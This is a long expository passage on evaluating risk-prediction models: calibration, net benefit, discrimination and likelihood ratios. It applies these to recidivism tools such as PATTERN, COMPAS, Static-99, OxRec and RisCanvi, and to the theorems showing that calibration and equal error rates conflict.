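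The errors were mostly small, with an average gap of 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points depending on the model. The hard-drive data covered almost 18,000 drives, and with that many cases a test such as Hosmer-Lemeshow rejects even slight miscalibration. But a small gap can matter when the outcome is rare. The hard-drive model predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within a year, and 4.3% did, so an operator who ordered spares from its predictions would have been short more than a quarter of the drives needed. Da Silva and Alvares checked this model on the data they used to fit it, so its errors on new drives may be larger.

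They also tested whether choosing a model by C-index gives a different result from choosing by a version of the Brier score. It did for the loans, where the model with the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) also had the higher error (0.547 against 0.481). For the other two subjects the rankings agreed, and the overall result was not statistically significant. The study shows that a high C-index does not guarantee correct probabilities, but it gives only weak evidence that researchers have been choosing the wrong models.

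### What to report

Ben Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the ADNEX guidance. They asked whether each measure is proper, and whether it either describes purely statistical performance or fully accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both conditions and fourteen met one. Only the *F1 score*, an average of PPV and sensitivity that many machine learning papers report, met neither.

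The group recommends four items for every medical model:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for people with and without the outcome.

Good discrimination and calibration are considered necessary but not enough to justify using a model. Poor discrimination suggests that developers should look for better predictors, and poor calibration suggests that the model does not fit the setting. Whether doctors would make better decisions with the model than without it has to be assessed separately.

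The third item can change the impression that an AUC gives, as it does for ADNEX. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating extensively on everyone, which is a modest gain for a model with an AUC of 0.91. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation but misses 20 cancers. Since each missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, the gain is equivalent to 116 fewer unnecessary operations among 894 women.

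A 2026 review of models for incontinence after childbirth, *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, also recommends that future studies report calibration routinely and add decision curves.

### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit can be calculated without measuring benefits and harms separately, because the formula needs only their ratio. A person reveals that ratio by naming the risk at which he or she would act. This is easier than putting a value on a missed cancer, although people may name a threshold without having thought through what it implies. Critics point out that nobody can measure the benefits and harms themselves. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* raises this about the "profit" and "loss" in an older formula by Peirce, from which net benefit derives.

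Thresholds also differ between people. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* discusses surgeons deciding whether to remove the seminal vesicles along with a cancerous prostate. Leaving them may let the cancer return and removing them may cause incontinence, so the right threshold depends on the patient and the surgeon. The paper proposes a weighted average of net benefit over thresholds. If half of patients had a threshold of 20% and half 50%, the three-band score would average 0.128 and the constant score 0.063. Weights are unnecessary when one option is best across the whole plausible range. ADNEX, for example, had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on either everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

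Another complaint is that the formula leaves out true negatives and false negatives. The Van Calster group replies that the weights already include both, because the benefit of a true positive is measured against missing that case, and the harm of a false positive against leaving a healthy person untreated. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, define an "overall net benefit" that also counts the people who go untreated. For the untreated, the formula is TN / n − (FN / n) × (1 − t) / t, where TN and FN are the true and false negatives. At 20%, the three-band score gets 0.360 − 0.040 × 4 = 0.200. The formula for the untreated equals a fixed amount plus (1 − t) / t times the ordinary net benefit, so at any one threshold both formulas rank tools in the same order.

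Net benefit also assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value. *Expected cost* instead adds up misses and false alarms, weighted by their harm, at whichever threshold gives the lowest total. Suppose a service considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm and has outcome data for the inflated score. It would move its threshold from 20% to, say, 50% and flag the same 600 people as the three-band score does at 20%, at the same expected cost. ADNEX underestimated risk in the test data, so its best threshold by expected cost was 6%, not 10%. Expected cost is the better guide for an agency that can adjust its threshold this way, and net benefit is better for users who can't, such as a family doctor who applies a national threshold to whatever number the computer displays.

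Small differences in net benefit may be due to chance, but statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Vickers et al. (2023) recommend estimating the probability that a model is beneficial and the value of collecting more data before deciding, neither of which a significance test provides.

The problem is harder when a prediction changes the outcome. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination and calibration after doctors start using it and still harm patients. Suppose a tool predicts an 80% risk of death for a group of patients, and doctors withhold a treatment that would have cut the risk to 40%. If 80% then die, the tool appears perfectly calibrated. Net benefit calculated from the same records would not reveal the harm either, because they don't include what would have happened with treatment.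 Detecting the harm requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without the tool, ideally in a trial.

### When people learn from the score

The argument for calibration near the threshold applies when someone acts directly on the score. But people also learn from scores, and a calibrated score may not be the best one to learn from. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 beginners estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed *blasts*, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer.

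Each participant first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after every one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI model's prediction after each judgment instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score. The model was right about 94% of the time. The researchers divided participants into three groups of 100 and showed each group the same model's predictions in a different form:

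- The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for a model that was so often right.
- The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than 80% of the cells.
- The third saw only the model's classification, "blast" or "non-blast".

Beginners were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their early estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Calibration error, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.046 in the first group and did not fall in the others.

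Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups. The first group did not become noticeably better than the others at telling the cells apart, since the differences in resolution were too small to separate from chance. Participants who saw the cautious model seem to have become less certain about everything, without learning which cells deserved more doubt. This was an improvement because they had been overconfident. The recalibrated model was accurate enough to justify its near-certainty, but the participants were not accurate enough to be that certain.

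The experiment tested beginners recruited online on one visual task with one model, and the final test came in the same session, so the effect may not last or extend to trained doctors. It measured how people judge without help. For decisions made with the AI present, the paper cites earlier work in which more extreme probabilities led to more accurate decisions because people trusted the advice more. The researchers suggest keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any version adjusted for teaching.

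## How recidivism tools score on each property

Researchers who test recidivism tools almost always report an AUC but seldom check calibration. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) looked for validation studies of 11 tools commonly used in sentencing. They found 36 studies, covering 597,665 people. Most gave only an AUC, and just two gave a measure of calibration. Two of the 11 tools had no eligible validation study. For two others, including OASys in England and Wales, only the developers had published validation studies.

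The AUCs are modest, ranging from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 independent validations with more than 500 people. The pooled AUC was 0.73 for the tool that US federal probation officers use, 0.66 for Static-99, which covers people convicted of sexual offences, and 0.64 for the widely used Level of Service Inventory-Revised. AUCs tended to be higher in small studies and in studies whose authors included a tool's developers. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 validations as having a high risk of bias.

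Pretrial tools have a similar record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The hypothetical three-band score has an AUC of 0.767. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that few validation studies report calibration. The same is true in forensic psychiatry, where 41 of the 50 studies in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reported only the AUC.

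One reason for the imbalance is that many tools produce only points or labels, so there are no predicted probabilities to check for calibration. COMPAS, for example, rates people from 1 to 10.

### PATTERN

PATTERN ranks people better than most of these tools. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left US federal prisons between October 2018 and September 2019. Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, so the researchers calculated each person's points afterwards from prison records.

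Men and women have separate PATTERN scales for any recidivism and for violent recidivism. Across these four scales and follow-up periods of one, two and three years, the AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found 0.75 to 0.79 for people released earlier. These figures use the points from each person's last assessment before release. With points from the first assessment, the three-year AUC on the men's scale for any recidivism was 0.739 instead of 0.775, so reassessing people during their sentences improves the ranking.

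The levels also separate people clearly. The table gives the share of men who were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. The percentages for each group come from the counts in the review's appendix.

| Level on the general scale | Men | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3,586 | 9.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 14,684 | 31.4% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 56.0% |
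| Medium | 8,582 | 58.9% | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| High | 8,284 | 77.5% | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 87.4% |

Only 34 Native American men were at the minimum level, so that figure is unreliable.

For most purposes the prisons use two groups, minimum or low and medium or high. People in the lower group on both the general and the violent scale can earn five extra days of credit for every 30 days of programmes. Merging the points into four levels, and then into two groups, loses information at each step. For men on the general scale, the three-year AUC falls from 0.775 for the points to 0.745 for the four levels and 0.705 for the two groups. In the higher group 68% of the men reoffended, compared with 27% in the lower group.

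The researchers could not test calibration because the scoring guide lists points and cut-offs but no expected rates. The Bureau of Prisons could make calibration testable by printing 9.6%, 31.4%, 58.9% and 77.5% next to the four levels. For the men in this study, those percentages would have a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.249 for a constant score of 46.8%. That is a skill score of 0.20, close to the three-band score's 0.23.

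The printed percentages would be wrong for some groups, however. At the low level, 56.0% of Native American men reoffended, slightly more than the 55.3% of Black men at the medium level. A single printed rate of 58.9% for the medium level would be 19 points too low for Native American men and almost 4 points too high for Black men.

The review measures this problem with a regression that compares people who have the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, Hispanic men were 4.3 percentage points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 percentage points more likely. Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score. On the violent scale, Black men were instead 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. The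 same score therefore means different risks for different groups, but because PATTERN doesn't state probabilities, nobody can tell which group's risk it gets right.

The gap for Black women has widened from 6.9 points among people released a year earlier. The gap for Black men has also widened, while the gap for Hispanic men has narrowed from about 6 points. The National Institute of Justice calls these disparities its leading concern about PATTERN. One possible remedy is to predict new convictions instead of arrests, but when the institute published the review, it did not know when conviction data would be available.

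Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also found in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* that PATTERN predicts recidivism well overall but overpredicts it for some groups and underpredicts it for others. Labrecque and Hester were the consultants for the official review, so the article is not an independent check on it.

The law requires a review every year. In January 2026, however, the list on the Federal Bureau of Prisons website still ended with the 2024 reports and showed no replacement for PATTERN. The next review was due to cover the first people scored with PATTERN while in prison. Its results would be hard to interpret because the pandemic affected both releases and arrests in 2020. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced in September that a new office would oversee the time credits, but the announcement does not mention PATTERN or a new review.

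### Tools that state a probability

Static-99 has published expected rates of reoffending for its scores, so its calibration can be tested. Both calibration results in Fazel and colleagues' 2022 review are for this tool, and both are ratios of expected to observed reoffenders. In a study of 17,455 American men the ratio was 1.90, so the tool predicted 19 arrests for a sexual offence for every 10 that happened. In a study of 475 men in California it was 1.30, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96. That range is compatible with both good calibration and predicting nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

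These ratios measure only mean calibration, but a ratio of 1.90 is enough to show that many of the published rates were wrong. A court that took those rates literally would have thought these men were, on average, almost twice as likely to reoffend as they actually were.

OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford using Swedish data, gives a probability of reoffending within one or two years of release. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of OxRec on 9,072 people who had left Dutch prisons and 6,329 people on probation. The tool predicted far more reoffending than occurred, because reoffending was less common in the Netherlands. Within two years, 16% of the Dutch prisoners had committed a new violent offence, compared with 21% of the Swedish ones. The overestimate was larger for people on probation.

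The researchers recalibrated the tool by lowering the baseline risk and multiplying the combined effect of the risk factors by a number below 1, which was 0.76 for violent reoffending by prisoners. Afterwards, the expected and observed totals matched. The AUC for violence was 0.68, down from 0.76 in Sweden, and recalibration could not raise it. Part of the drop may come from the Dutch records, which lacked some of the original risk factors and had only rough substitutes for others. For example, the researchers used a note that someone was "drinking a lot" in place of a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder.

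Even after recalibration, the tool was of little use at high thresholds. Among the Dutch prisoners, flagging everyone with a predicted risk of violence above 30% would catch 12% of those who went on to commit a violent offence, and 27% of the flags would be correct. If the tool were perfectly calibrated, more than 30% of the flags would be correct. The confidence interval for the 27% figure runs from 23% to 32%, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

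As far as the researchers knew in 2019, agencies were using risk tools on new populations without recalibrating them. The results for Static-99 and OxRec suggest that this is risky, since both tools overstated risk. Overstated risks can lead to longer detention or closer supervision than people's actual risk justifies.

### How strong a flag has to be when the outcome is rare

A tool's AUC is a poor guide to how often its individual flags are correct. PATTERN's violent scale for women had an AUC of 0.760, one of the better figures for any recidivism tool, but only 5 of the 56 women at the high level had a new arrest for violence within a year of release. Among all 5,157 women, 102 (2.0%) had such an arrest.

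Pollanen derives how strong a flag must be to avoid this. The *likelihood ratio* (LR) of a flag is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. It measures how many times likelier the tool is to flag a person who will have the outcome than a person who will not. Let s be the sensitivity, q the false positive rate and π the base rate. A share sπ of all people are true positives and a share q(1 − π) are false positives. Dividing the first by the second gives

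PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × π / (1 − π).

The flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by LR. For a share α of flags to be correct, the tool therefore needs

LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π.

In the running example, flagging the high band has a sensitivity of 46.7% and a false positive rate of 8.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.4. The base rate of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.33, equivalent to a positive predictive value of 70%. At a base rate of 3%, a flag with the same likelihood ratio would be right only 14% of the time.

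Pollanen's main example of a real tool is COMPAS. Among 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in data ProPublica published in 2016, the "high risk" label for violence had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%. This gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate in this group was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct. Far fewer released defendants, usually between 2% and 5%, are arrested for a violent felony before trial.

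| Base rate | LR needed for half the flags to be correct | PPV with an LR of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 65% |
| 17.3% | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32.3 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |

At a base rate of 3%, 30 of every 1,000 released defendants would be arrested for violence. A label as strong as the one in Broward County would flag 12 of them and 89 of the other 970. If a court detained everyone flagged, it would detain eight or nine people for each violent offence prevented, assuming that detention prevents the offence.

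Recalibration would leave the likelihood ratio and positive predictive value unchanged at the corresponding threshold. It would make the tool less misleading, though, because the flagged group would get a risk estimate of 12% instead of the label "high risk".

### What the bound depends on

The formula is exact and holds for any way of flagging people, including a judge's intuition. The conclusion about real tools also depends on estimates of how strong current tools are, how rare violence is, and how often a flag should be correct.

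Pollanen estimates that current tools have an LR between 2 and 6. Pollanen inferred part of this range from published AUCs, because few studies report error rates at the thresholds in use. The range is consistent with the LR of 2.7 over three years for PATTERN's high level on the men's violent scale, and with the LR of about 2 for the OxRec flag at 30%.

A tool could raise its LR by flagging only the most extreme scores, but it would then miss almost everyone who goes on to violence. If the scores of people with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.70, a threshold high enough to reach an LR of 32 would catch about one in 50,000 of the people who go on to violence. Real scores need not follow bell curves, so an unusually informative risk factor could do better.

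The base rate is harder to estimate because it comes only from defendants whom judges released. If judges detained the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants would be higher. That would make the requirement easier to meet, so the analysis is not conservative in this respect, contrary to what Pollanen says. Even so, if the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would still need an LR of about 16. An LR of 4.3 would be enough only if almost 19% of defendants would be violent if released. Pollanen also cites research in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

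The most debatable choice is the target of 50%. Pollanen chooses it by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not", and notes that federal judges in one survey put "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75%. But the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If preventing a violent offence matters eight times as much as avoiding a needless detention, the threshold is 11%, and a flag that is right 12% of the time just passes. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by legal scholars that puts the threshold far above 50%. People who disagree about the threshold will disagree about the flag, even if they accept every number in the table. For milder measures, such as a reminder of a court date or an offer of treatment, a 12% risk may well be enough.

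Pollanen also argues that policing affects the scores. Many tools count past arrests and similar records. If police arrest people more often in some neighbourhoods, residents who will never be violent accumulate more of these records, so the tools flag them more often. In a numerical example, two groups have the same base rate of 3% and the same sensitivity of 62.4%, but the false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more heavily policed group. The PPV is then 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is only illustrative, because the flag for the first group has an LR of 57, roughly ten times what any real tool achieves.

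### Whether a tool only has to beat a judge

Defenders of these tools can reply that a judge will decide with or without one, so a tool with a PPV of 12% is still worth having if judges do worse on their own. This is a sound argument about which method to use. The bound applies to judges as well as tools, and judges who detain people by intuition have no published error rate.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of risk tools with people have produced mixed results. They explain that judges and tools work with different information. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which the tool's records leave out, but may also be swayed by a defendant's manner or by fatigue. Experiments that give people and tools the same facts remove the judge's extra information. Studies of real courts keep it, but can't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi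 also conclude that introducing tools has so far had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. Judges often override the tools' recommendations, and there is little evidence on when overriding them improves decisions.

If the tools clearly ranked people better than judges do, a court should prefer the tool's ranking to the judge's. Whether to detain the people at the top of that ranking would still depend on how many of them would be violent and how bad it is to detain those who would not be.

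### What COMPAS predicts

A tool can also rank people well for a reason its users did not intend. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not measure. She applies the test to the 1-to-10 COMPAS rating in the Broward County data. The rating predicts rearrest within two years with an AUC of 0.702, whether a defendant is under 25 with an AUC of 0.690, and whether a defendant is Black with an AUC of 0.679.

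Coston applies Platt scaling to the rating separately for each outcome, calculates the loss for every defendant, and tests whether the loss is lower for rearrest than for youth or race. She does not rely on the AUCs because nobody can say how large a difference should count. COMPAS did not pass either comparison. The result was not close for youth, but for race the p-value was 0.0255, just above the cut-off of 0.025 after a correction for testing two hypotheses. Coston treats both results as inconclusive because the test is designed to avoid wrongly approving a score and may fail to approve a good one.

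The result for age is weaker than it looks. Recalibration does not make losses comparable between outcomes with different base rates, because the loss of a calibrated score is uncertainty minus resolution, and uncertainty depends on the base rate. Coston's figures imply that nearly half of the defendants were rearrested but only a fifth to a quarter were under 25. Even a calibrated constant score would have a Brier score of about 0.25 for rearrest and 0.17 for youth, so it would seem to predict youth better. The comparison with race is fairer, because about half of the defendants were Black, which is close to the share rearrested.

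Age also predicts rearrest, so any good tool would tend to give younger people higher scores. The three AUCs show how closely the COMPAS rating follows age and race, but not whether it adds predictive information beyond them. To find out, an analyst could compare its AUC with that of an age-only model, or calculate its AUC among people of the same age. Coston cites earlier work in which models using only age and prior offences performed about as well as more complex ones. She also notes that the data omit defendants who stayed in detention, and that rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

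### Equally good models in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a rating of low, medium or high risk of returning to prison on a new sentence within five years. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, of whom 29% returned.

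RisCanvi's accuracy was 71.5%, but flagging nobody would have been right 71% of the time. It missed 84% of the people who returned and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. Its flags are informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, but it flags so few people that it behaves almost like a constant score at its threshold.

Singh and Castillo then built simple point scores from the records of earlier releases. Many different sets of points worked about equally well, so a prisoner's result might depend on an arbitrary choice between them. They compared how 78 such models classified the same people. Two models picked at random classified about 91% of people the same way. All 78 classified roughly 70% of people the same way, and most of the disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

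Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee nearly this much agreement. If each of 78 models were wrong about 35% of people, which is close to the error rate here, two of them might agree about as few as 54% of people. The models in Catalonia agreed more because they made mostly the same mistakes, although they gave quite different weights to the individual facts. Earlier studies, including some of COMPAS, found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that part of the difference may arise because they kept only models that had similar error rates across groups and never raised a person's score for progress in prison.

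For the remaining 30% of people, they propose using the lowest score from any of the models, so that doubt favours the prisoner. Compared with a single model of the same kind, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%.

Some of that gain probably comes from correcting a calibration error. People released between 2015 and 2018 could enter the training data only if they had already returned to prison, because five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, reoffenders made up about 55% of the training data but 29% of the test data. Models trained on such data flag too many people, and taking the lowest of 78 scores reduces the number of flags. Raising the threshold of a single model would do the same, and comparing the two methods would show how much the 78 models add.

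## Calibration within groups and its limits as a test of fairness

A Black man and a white man with the same PATTERN total have different average risks of a new arrest. PATTERN therefore fails a common test of fairness, *calibration within groups*. If G is the group a person belongs to, the test requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

With two groups, the three-band score would have to pass six checks instead of three. A score can pass the overall checks and fail the within-group ones, as in the earlier example of younger and older people in the high band.

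COMPAS ratings are not probabilities, so researchers test them with a looser form of calibration, which Chouldechova (2017) calls by the same name in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, whatever that rate is. If scores meet this requirement, an agency can convert them into probabilities with one table for everybody; otherwise, no single table is right for every group.

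### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were arrested again over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a defendant as flagged if the rating is 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high. The percentages below come from the article's counts.

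| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrest among people not flagged | 35.0% | 28.8% |

COMPAS flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among people who were not arrested again, and it missed white defendants far more often among people who were. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

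Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it objected that error rates ignore the groups' different base rates and argued that the tool is equally accurate for both. It relied on predictive values such as those in the last two rows of the table, which differ much less between the groups than the error rates do. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument from the same data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. In the low band, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. A label therefore meant roughly the same risk for both groups, with the largest gap in the low band.

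The scores also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. ProPublica calculated a concordance, the version of AUC for event times, of 0.625 for white defendants and 0.623 for Black defendants. An earlier study by Northpointe had found 0.69 and 0.67.

In its reply to the company, ProPublica counted only the "high" label as a flag. The gap grew, and Black defendants without a new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to have a flag. ProPublica also cited the likelihood ratio of a flag, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It wrongly inferred from this that a flagged white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. In its own table, the rates were 59% for flagged white defendants and 63% for flagged Black defendants. The odds of reoffending after a flag are the likelihood ratio times the group's starting odds, which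 were 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for Black defendants.

COMPAS does much worse on calibration by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that fewer than 50% of women with a rating of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. If women reoffend less than men with similar records, a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk, so calibration within groups can require a tool to use group membership. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

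The result for race also depends on the length of the follow-up. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) compared how soon Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS label were rearrested. They detected no difference at first, but a difference in the low-risk group became statistically significant after about nine months, and it remained when they compared people with the same rating from 1 to 10. The difference may have taken time to appear partly because few people are rearrested in the first months, which makes early differences hard to detect. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support may explain the gap. Their test shows only that the rating doesn't account for it, so differences in policing could also be the cause.

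### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides in the dispute had calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova showed how the figures depend on each other. Her identity follows from the formula for the strength of a flag, PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × p / (1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. The likelihood ratio LR is (1 − FNR) / FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Solving for FPR gives

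FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the flag produces no false positives or misses everyone who has the outcome.

With ProPublica's figures, the formula gives false positive rates of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. If white defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants and differed only in their base rate, their false positive rate would be 0.65 × 0.588 × 0.72, or 27.5%, so most of the gap would remain.

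The running example shows the same effect with a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500. In group A 200 people reoffend, a base rate of 40%, and in group B 100 do, a base rate of 20%. The three bands are distributed like this:

| Band | Group A: people | Group A: reoffend | Group B: people | Group B: reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10%) | 50 | 5 | 350 | 35 |
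| Middle (30%) | 300 | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| High (70%) | 150 | 105 | 50 | 35 |

The three-band score is calibrated in both groups because, in each group, the people in every band reoffend at the band's stated rate. If a service flags everyone with a score above 50%, the PPV is 70% in both groups. But the service flags 45 of the 300 people in group A who do not reoffend (15%), and only 15 of the 400 in group B (3.75%). It misses 47.5% of reoffenders in group A and 65% in group B.

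The service would have to miss 87% of group A's reoffenders to bring the group's false positive rate down to 3.75% without changing the PPV. Chouldechova did this calculation for COMPAS and found that the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%, to give them the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants. She thinks it is sometimes better to let the PPV differ between the groups, for example by setting a different threshold for each.

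Changing the threshold that applies to everyone does not remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and gave them a calibrated score. The gap in error rates between the groups did not close at any threshold.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

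The formula above describes flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, so it holds before anyone chooses a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
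- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

A short proof follows an argument in Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated in a group with base rate p, the group's average score equals p, so

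p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

If a group has base rate p, and the average score is x for members without the outcome and y for members with it, then mean calibration requires p = py + (1 − p)x. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is above zero, the equation gives p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y), so both groups must have the same base rate. If x is zero, then y must be 1, and the score gives 0% to everyone without the outcome and 100% to everyone with it. Mean calibration within groups is therefore enough to conflict with the balance conditions when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

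Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone the shared base rate as their score always meets all three. For example, if 30% of each group reoffended, a score of 30% for everyone would be calibrated in both groups and perfectly balanced. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

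*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends these results from particular sets of criteria to any finite list of them. It also proves that if base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from a score, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything useful for prediction. For a score with a few values, this is because each group's distribution of scores is a mixture of the distributions for its reoffenders and non-reoffenders, weighted by its base rate. If each of these distributions is the same across groups but the base rates differ, the mixtures can match only if reoffenders and non-reoffenders have the same distribution of scores, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

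### Two ways to be constant

The conflict is easiest to see with scores that use no information about individuals beyond their group. If the agency gave all 1,000 people in the example a score of 30%, the score would be calibrated in the population as a whole, but 10 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B. If it instead gave everyone their own group's base rate, 40% for A and 20% for B, the scores would be calibrated in both groups, for the same reason that a constant score equal to the base rate is calibrated in a single population.

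Using group base rates as scores appears to rank people. Of the 210,000 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, 80,000 pair a reoffender in group A with a non-reoffender in group B, so the reoffender scores higher. The non-reoffender scores higher in 30,000 pairs, and the other 100,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (80,000 + 50,000) / 210,000 = 0.619. But within each group everybody has the same score and the AUC is 0.5, so the whole improvement over the constant score comes from knowing which group a person belongs to.

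If the agency flags everyone with a score above 30%, it flags all of group A and nobody in group B. The false positive rate is 100% in group A and 0% in group B, and the false negative rates are the reverse. Members of group A can do nothing to avoid being flagged, but an audit of calibration within groups would find no error.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness of each kind a score has. For any score that is calibrated overall,

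miscalibration + imbalance = Brier score × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of non-reoffenders).

Miscalibration is the average gap between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the average gap between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome. Both averages give more weight to scores or outcomes that many people in both groups have. Group A contains 200 of the 300 reoffenders and 300 of the 700 others, so its share of the reoffenders exceeds its share of the others by 0.238.

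| Score | Brier score | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Each group's base rate | 0.200 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Three-band score | 0.162 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

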